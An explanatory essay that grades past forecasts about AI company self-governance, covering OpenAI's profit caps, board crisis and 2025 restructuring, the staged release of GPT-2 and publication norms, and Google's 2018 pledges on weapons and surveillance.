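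Returns for the first investors were capped at 100 times what they put in. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. The 100-times cap would give the nonprofit very little unless OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would take effect only after $1 billion in returns. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, which is still 40 times the investment, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing.

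Later investors had different caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested in July 2019 and was not part of the first round. OpenAI didn't disclose Microsoft's cap. The Fletcher School therefore seems to have confused Microsoft with the earlier investors when it stated that OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its investment.

In the announcement, OpenAI also said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". On a strict reading, OpenAI promised to keep its mission but only hoped to keep its structure.

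### Predictions about the new company

OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and to give later investors lower caps on their returns. It said it could do the most good by developing technology and "not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

The hope about products was the first to fail. Altman's draft had left room for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". The published version dropped those words, although he was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. Four months later, OpenAI agreed to license some of its technology through Microsoft. Brockman told Fortune that if a licence was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it", but OpenAI itself would decide whether it was. OpenAI began selling access to its language models in June 2020.

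Defenders of the change mostly cited cost. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that the new arrangement "isn't much of a shift internally".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, had given Musk a more mixed forecast in January 2018. He thought turning for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would take attention from research and investors might push in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and could see no other way for it to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Karpathy was right that a for-profit OpenAI would attract investment, but it did not need Tesla to do so. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The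 Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk gave one of the few numerical forecasts of the period. In December 2018 he said that without a "dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI made such a change three months later, so his forecast went untested.

Critics doubted that the limits would mean much. TechCrunch asked why OpenAI needed a cap of 100x when 10x or 20x would still have allowed huge returns, and expected the need for profit to influence its decisions from then on. Vice noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how its technology would earn those returns. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, raised the most specific doubts in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), which he wrote the day after the announcement and published the following year. He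 asked what would prevent "further slides to for-profitness" after the first one, and how anyone could know that "the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on". He raised these as concerns rather than predictions, and gave no date.

### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made its most unusual promise in its 2018 Charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival project and help it instead. Musk replied to the draft with "Sounds fine". In 2019 OpenAI went a little further, saying it was willing to merge with such a project even if investors got "reduced or zero payouts".

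When two laboratories are close to a dangerous technology, each has a reason to skip safety work so as not to lose the race. OpenAI's promise to stop racing was meant to remove that reason for the other laboratory, but the Charter's loose terms made the promise hard to believe. OpenAI's main rivals never made the same commitment. A Metaculus question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*, resolved "yes" for OpenAI and "no" for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2025.

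Forecasters didn't expect OpenAI to act on the promise soon. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would trigger the clause before 2026 or before 2031.

| Date of forecast | Before 2026 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12% | 25% |
| November 2025 | 1% | 12% |
| June 2026 | Resolved "no" | 8% |

The October 2024 forecast for 2026 has a Brier score of about 0.015, which is very good. The 1% forecast scores even better but deserves little credit, because the deadline was only weeks away. Fewer than 30 people took part. Some may have doubted that any rival would get close enough to AGI, while others may have doubted that OpenAI would help one that did, and we can't tell from the "no" outcome which group was right.

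OpenAI has since stopped stressing its promise to step aside for a rival. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles Altman published in April 2026 don't mention it, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would "need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. In September 2026 he backed a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and said OpenAI would match an Anthropic commitment on outside evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. If competitors need a waiver even to agree to slow down, which is a much smaller step than one of them ceasing to compete, antitrust law might also have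 obstructed the 2018 promise.

### The board uses its power

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, had compiled about 70 pages of evidence, according to gentic.news's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The board had the legal right to dismiss him without any investor's agreement.

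The board couldn't keep Altman out. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had removed him. During the crisis, Reuters reported that the board had approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, which he declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival, but the directors were looking for new leadership and nobody had said that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

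In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual. Musk's view held up better, as nearly all the staff threatened to leave together in 2023.

The 2019 protections addressed directors' financial interest in the outcome, but not that of employees and a main investor, and the board needed both to run the company. The directors may still have been wrong to dismiss Altman, and the staff may have cared about more than money. The directors explained themselves so poorly that many employees may have thought the decision was a mistake.

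### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work. OpenAI's reason was again money, because investors wanted ordinary shares and had made part of their recent funding conditional on a restructuring. Former employees, academics and charities asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan, since both supervise charities in their states. The opponents argued that the public would lose its legal protection against a company that put profit first.

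OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. It said the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still dropped the caps. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general required that the Foundation's safety committee be able to halt the release of a model, and that the corporation's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

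Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps for all investors and employees had totaled $300 billion (an invented figure), and that the nonprofit would have received money only after they had taken their returns.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
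| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the two arrangements pay the Foundation the same at about $405 billion. Below that, it does better with its shares, and well above it, the old caps would have given it far more. The Foundation can claim extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap, but new investors will dilute its 26% stake. Still, the nonprofit gave up the larger payout that the caps were meant to secure if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for a more certain share of ordinary success.

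Critics say the nonprofit's control is now mostly nominal. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the agreement, judged that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. California had required a second director who served only the nonprofit, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The review also lists conflicts of interest, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US financial regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

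For years, a related clause would have stripped Microsoft of its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who traced its wording through OpenAI's web pages.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reported that she thought Brockman's notes could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's fraud claim. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and break up the for-profit company.

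Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans by 2021, which put his claims outside the three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Because the case turned on timing, the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk, and the result doesn't show whether the founders meant what they announced in 2015. For checking old forecasts, the trial is useful mainly for the evidence it made public.

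### Profit, the cap and legal control

The forecast that profit would win can reasonably be read in at least two ways, and its accuracy depends on the reading. If it means that OpenAI would come to be financed like other technology companies, it came true in October 2025, about six and a half years after the critics made it. OpenAI kept its founding words about financial return in its tax filings for almost as long. The filing for 2024 removed them, cutting the mission to a single sentence and dropping the word "safely", as Willison showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026).

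If the forecast means that OpenAI would choose money whenever money and safety conflicted, it should count as unclear because the record is mixed. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, reported that the company had ruled out selling shares to the public that year because of safety concerns, and it also paused some training in 2026. But a delayed share sale may cost investors little, so it may not show that OpenAI put safety ahead of money.

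OpenAI did not keep the cap. It was right about later rounds, though these mattered less. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap of 100 would pass 1,000 in thirteen years, which is the change Irpan had asked about. Irpan's concern was right in direction and, if anything, too mild, because OpenAI abolished the caps before the increases could matter much.

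The forecast that the nonprofit would keep legal control has come true so far, and the critics who expected OpenAI to become an entirely ordinary company were wrong about that. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit. In 2024 it planned to end nonprofit control, and it changed course after talks with two attorneys general who had legal power over its charitable assets. The profit caps were a matter between OpenAI and its investors, who welcomed their removal. Nonprofit control survived because public officials could insist on it, so its survival is weak evidence that a company will keep a promise that nobody outside it can enforce.

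## Openness and publication norms, 2015 to 2020

When OpenAI's founders announced their nonprofit in December 2015, they promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world (Fortune, 2015). No public official had the power to enforce this promise in the way that two attorneys general later enforced nonprofit control.

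The promise to encourage publication was weak, because an organisation could keep it and still publish little. Altman went further in an interview that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015): "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." This was a clear forecast, and it proved wrong in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2.

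### Early arguments for sharing less

Alexander thought the plan was dangerous. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start, perhaps because the best researchers have joined the careful team. If Dr. Good publishes everything, he loses that head start, and developers have to move as fast as the least careful one or lose the race.

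This argument assumes that AI will go from weak to superhuman very quickly and that controlling it will be hard. Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would help stop any one company from gaining too much power. He hoped that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly", but he didn't predict that OpenAI would become secretive.

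Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the public should oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need a great deal of computing power. If he was right, a careless amateur could download the code but wouldn't have the machines to run it.

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks, and Sutskever was worried about someone unscrupulous who had the hardware. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup" (OpenAI, 2024). VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted another part of the message, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

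Three weeks after OpenAI publicly promised openness, its chief scientist wrote in an email that he expected the openness to be temporary. His email was a much better guide to OpenAI's later conduct than the promise, although he was predicting the behaviour of a company he helped run.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through the same issues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Publishing helps researchers build a reputation, he explained, so a company that wants to recruit the best ones has a selfish reason to let them publish. He also made the argument about racing more precise. Sharing code and algorithms shortens every developer's lead, which can leave the leader too little time for safety work. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but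 one with a three-month lead can't.

Bostrom noted that this argument mattered less in the early years, because anything published then would probably have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. A project could therefore start open and become closed later. But he also saw that a company that can stop sharing whenever it likes gives no assurance that everyone will share in the benefits, and providing that assurance was one of the main reasons for openness.

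OpenAI's 2018 Charter made Sutskever's private expectation public. It said that OpenAI still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and that it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less. Its forecast that OpenAI would publish less needs a separate grade from its forecast that safety would be the reason.

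### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, and about half of its continuations were reasonable when the topic was common in its training data.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset, because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI instead released a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size. It quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and said its concerns might grow over time, but admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It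 knew that other groups could build their own version, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The small model, to everyone |
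| May | 355 million | The medium model, to everyone; the two largest, to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | The large model, to everyone, with a legal agreement other groups could use to share models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model, with its code and weights (the trained parameters) |

Other groups could replicate GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI to release it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Two master's students at Brown University published their copy to show that a malicious group could easily make one too. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, trained a model of the full size and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He wrote in *Addendum* that his model might not be very useful for generating text, but that releasing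 it "would undermine my overall message".

Several organisations followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face held back a large chatbot model, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a medium-sized text generator, and a team in Seattle at first withheld the largest version of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". But this restraint didn't last long. The Grover team released its largest model within months, and by November other developers had published models bigger than GPT-2.

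OpenAI's partners tested how dangerous GPT-2 might be. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million model, OpenAI was more willing to release it. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful.

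OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no one doing it. It acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. GPT-2 probably wasn't very useful to criminals. Withholding the best model is a less likely explanation for the lack of misuse, because the 774-million-parameter model had been public since August and its text was nearly as convincing.

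Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, has a more favourable view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing AI risks to financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20.

### What people expected GPT-2 to start

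Machine learning researchers mostly disliked the decision, while policy researchers mostly welcomed it, according to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security. Many of the machine learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt and thought that other scientists would find it harder to check OpenAI's work.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said OpenAI was using its influence to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible" (The Lowdown Blog, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, 2019). She thought academics would suffer most because they couldn't afford to train such models themselves.

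The digital rights group EFF made the clearest forecast. It argued that companies already had commercial reasons to hide their data and code, and that they published mainly because everyone else did. If a respected laboratory stopped publishing, large companies might decide they could stop too. EFF warned that "we could start to see fewer publications" and something like an arms race between corporate giants.

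OpenAI's supporters expected that withholding its full language model would lead to better rules. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make lasting progress only if researchers considered misuse before releasing their models. CSET called the discussion a step in the right direction but expected years of further debate. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, cited the groups that had already followed OpenAI as evidence that a norm was forming.

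Crootof also recognized that companies might abuse such a norm by exaggerating the danger of their research to justify self-interested secrecy. She thought public criticism could discourage this if companies explained what their systems could do and why they were withholding details, so that other researchers could judge whether the danger was credible.

The critics' forecast did better. Staged release never became a general rule, and even companies that wanted it found it difficult to carry out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. In 2021, the Partnership on AI published recommendations on responsible publication, but companies continued to make their own decisions. OpenAI kept the idea of gradual release and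 applied it to products. Its 2026 principles describe "iterative deployment" as a long-held strategy, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 caused the later secrecy, as EFF feared. Companies had strong commercial reasons to become secretive once language models were worth billions of dollars, and they might have done so even if OpenAI had published everything in 2019.

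### Rules from biology and computer security

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Biologists have sometimes gone further. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The board reversed its position the following year, after the scientists revised their papers.

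Several people wanted similar screening for AI. Crootof suggested that researchers weigh how likely and severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what society would lose if they didn't publish. She left open whether the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government should decide. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who would get early access to a model. If the developer chooses, auditors may fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

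EFF thought the comparison with computer security was useless. It argued that no software maker could fix the problem of believable fake news, so there was nobody to warn privately and no date by which publication would become safe. In its view, society had to adapt, and needed to understand the technology to do so.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also thought that the vulnerability lay in society, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They first considered how much a publication helps attackers. It makes little difference to those who could make the discovery alone or who couldn't use it. It helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, where attackers are skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it. Publishing code also helps less skilled attackers, and publishing trained weights helps those who can't afford the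 training.

They then asked how much it helps defenders, which depends on whether a fix exists and how easily the fix spreads. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often more like the lock problem. They described criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful and hard to change. Detectors might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive.

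Shevlane and Dafoe also had an answer to the students at Brown. They argued that many attackers can't copy a model even if the most capable ones can, and that a researcher who expects someone else to publish soon should ask what they would want the whole field to decide. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with EFF about whether a warning helps. EFF was probably right about GPT-2, since people could learn to distrust text online and the model did little damage. The argument for caution is stronger when a model gives attackers an ability that has no good defence. Shevlane and Dafoe also did not count the wider benefits of publishing, including outsiders' ability to see what companies are building, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

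### The NeurIPS impact statement

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a milder kind of screening in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits, though researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed something similar in 2018. They wanted reviewers to require disclosure of harmful uses, not to reject papers because of them.

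Supporters hoped that writing the statements would teach researchers to anticipate harm. Critics replied that computer scientists had no training in predicting social effects and would write guesses or boilerplate. Prunkl and colleagues, including Dafoe, wrote in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021 that the rule could improve researchers' foresight, but warned about the lack of guidance, the time it would take and the difficulty of the task.

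NeurIPS's 2020 requirement that papers include a broader impact statement had very little effect on which papers it accepted. Of 9,467 submissions, 13 went through a separate ethics review, and the organisers rejected four of those on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of the statements in 2021 and found that authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some in much more detail than others. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded in 2022 that such a rule needs clearer guidance and better incentives. Both studies examined only the statements, so they don't show whether writing them changed anyone's research.

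NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. The 2025 checklist still included a question on whether authors had discussed positive and negative effects on society, among many questions about experiments and data. The supporters therefore made the topic routine, but the requirement was much weaker than the one they had started with. Conference rules also cannot affect research that a company decides not to submit.

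### Fewer details and more open models

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a long 2020 paper that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters. But it kept the weights private and sold access through an online service. Its 98-page report on GPT-4, in March 2023, did not give the model's size, hardware, training method or data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" in a paragraph that *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) brought to wide attention.

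Google DeepMind became more secretive too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had tightened its internal review of papers and could delay "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked research in which its Gemini model compared badly with rivals.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users.

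| Edition | Developers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because a change of method let developers submit information they hadn't published before. The 2025 edition covered some new companies and used new criteria, so the fall isn't an exact measure of changed behaviour either. Still, an average of 40 means that most developers withhold most of this information. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the most powerful models.

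The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In 2022 Facebook's parent, Meta, released OPT-175B as an alternative to GPT-3, and Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness* asked whether Facebook had "out-open[ed]" OpenAI. Meta's later Llama models and those of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek reached far more people. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

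In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that Chinese companies now produce the best open-weight models. He describes a debate over whether to ban such models because criminals could use them for hacking, and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta among the companies behind an open letter on the subject. His 2015 essay was mainly about a different risk, that a careless developer would build an AI nobody could control. The two assumptions behind that essay have not yet been fully tested.

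Open weights are only part of what OpenAI promised in 2015. A user can modify its 2025 models but cannot see the data OpenAI trained them on. *Open for Business* (2023) found that even when a model is very open, large companies almost always own the resources to build one from scratch or run it at scale. This supports Hibbard's point about computing power and means that publishing weights does less to spread that power than OpenAI's founders had hoped.

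The forecast that laboratories would publish less was therefore right about the technical details of the leading American models. It came true for OpenAI within a year of the Charter, when the company withheld GPT-2, and took longer elsewhere. It would be wrong if applied to everything AI companies publish, since they still release many papers and some powerful models. The State of AI Report's forecast that a laboratory would "go dark" and a crowd forecast on company publications were attempts to make the idea more precise.

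### Safety or competition

The evidence for a safety motive is strongest in the early years. Sutskever wrote in a private email that safety was the reason for becoming less open, years before OpenAI had a product to protect. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in full after looking for misuse and finding little, which a company guarding a trade secret would have been unlikely to do. But it created its for-profit company less than a month after withholding GPT-2, so it may already have been thinking about the commercial value of later models.

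By 2020, safety was only one of the motives for withholding a model. OpenAI gave three plausible reasons for selling access to GPT-3 and keeping the weights private. It could cut off customers who misused the model, the income would pay for research, and most organisations would struggle to run such a large model.

The week GPT-4 was released, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for withholding details about the model, though he expected that to change. Li similarly blamed capitalism for the closing of AI research in *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*. The Financial Times report on DeepMind also points to competition, since hiding a poor comparison with a rival protects the company's reputation but doesn't make anyone safer.

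The 2025 transparency index found that developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models. This is further evidence that misuse is not their only concern. A company worried only about misuse would guard its weights and any dangerous techniques, but would have less reason to hide how people use its products or what harm those products do. Disclosing training data can also expose a company to copyright lawsuits, a third motive for secrecy that none of the early forecasters discussed.

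Safety still affects some decisions. Altman delayed OpenAI's open-weight models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that safety concerns would make Meta "careful about what we choose to open source". OpenAI has also published a lot of safety research, as the Charter expected. But competition can push companies toward secrecy or openness. It gave OpenAI a reason to hide GPT-4's design in 2023 and a reason to release open models after DeepSeek's success in 2025.

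The Charter's forecast about motive was right for GPT-2 and mostly wrong for GPT-4. EFF came closer, because it expected companies to use a safety precedent to justify commercial secrecy. OpenAI could make its safety explanation easier to believe by showing independent auditors what it hides from competitors. The GPT-4 report said that OpenAI was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with outside advisers, but it set no date and left the choice of advisers to OpenAI.

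## Pledges on weapons and face recognition, 2018 to 2020

A pledge not to sell to armies or police forces is a harder test of self-governance than keeping research secret, which costs an AI company little and may protect its income, because the pledge means turning customers away. Google made the best-known pledge of this kind in June 2018, after its employees protested.

### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch. It wanted software that could pick out people, vehicles and buildings. Google supplied image recognition tools, and the press reported its role in March 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review.

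Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The petition demanded a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Managers had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The petitioners replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

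The contract was small for Google. It was worth about $15 million at first, according to leaked emails, though Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google said at the start of June that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, according to the Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

### What the principles ruled out

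Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. Two of them were about weapons and surveillance:

- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"

The weapons exclusion was fairly clear, but it covered much less than the petition had asked for. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The surveillance exclusion was vaguer because it depended on international norms, and governments disagree about which ones they accept.

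These words might not have ruled out Project Maven. Software that finds a vehicle in a video doesn't injure anyone, and it is debatable whether it "directly" helps someone else to do so. A Google representative told The Verge that the company would not have taken the project under the new principles, because it was too close to the line. That reflected how cautiously Google meant to read its rules, and a later management could read them differently.

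Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, but it also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google had left itself room to change its mind, as OpenAI did by saying it might update its structure.

### What people expected in 2018

Few of the best-known reactions predicted how long Google's pledge would last. Kelleher called it vague on the day it came out. EFF recommended that independent reviewers check whether Google was following it. Most of the predictions were about the consequences of doing military work or refusing it.

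Protesters at Google predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Google ended the contract, so nobody can test the prediction as written. Google has since taken on much broader military work and lost some staff over it, including DeepMind's Alex Turner, but it remains one of the leading AI developers, so "irreparably" looks wrong.

In May 2018 the scholars Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman wrote an open letter supporting the protesters, and more than a thousand academics signed it. They expected object recognition to become a basis for automated targeting. They also thought commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The first prediction has held up well. Other contractors continued Maven without Google, and AI-enabled targeting featured prominently in the US campaign against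 Iran in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The second is still unclear, because the public record doesn't show how carefully people check the software's suggestions.

Defence commentators argued that Google was wrong to withdraw. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, said in June 2018 that the protesters were ignoring the lives the software could save. He also complained that Google ran an AI centre in China and said he expected its work to reach the Chinese military. That October, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft said the same month that it would keep supplying the armed forces.

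None of these critics said when Google would give in, but they described the pressures it would face: rivalry with China, a large customer, and competitors happy to serve that customer.

### Six years and eight months

The pledge affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It gave two reasons, either of which might have been enough on its own: it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and it lacked some of the required security certifications.

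Google later signed contracts that came close to the limits of its pledge. In 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Google said the contract was not aimed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Employees who protested against it in 2024 had much less success than the Maven protesters, and Google dismissed about 50 people.

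Google replaced its 2018 principles on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing them. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, gave as reasons that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

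| Ruled out in 2018 | In the 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |
| Weapons and other technology meant to injure people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
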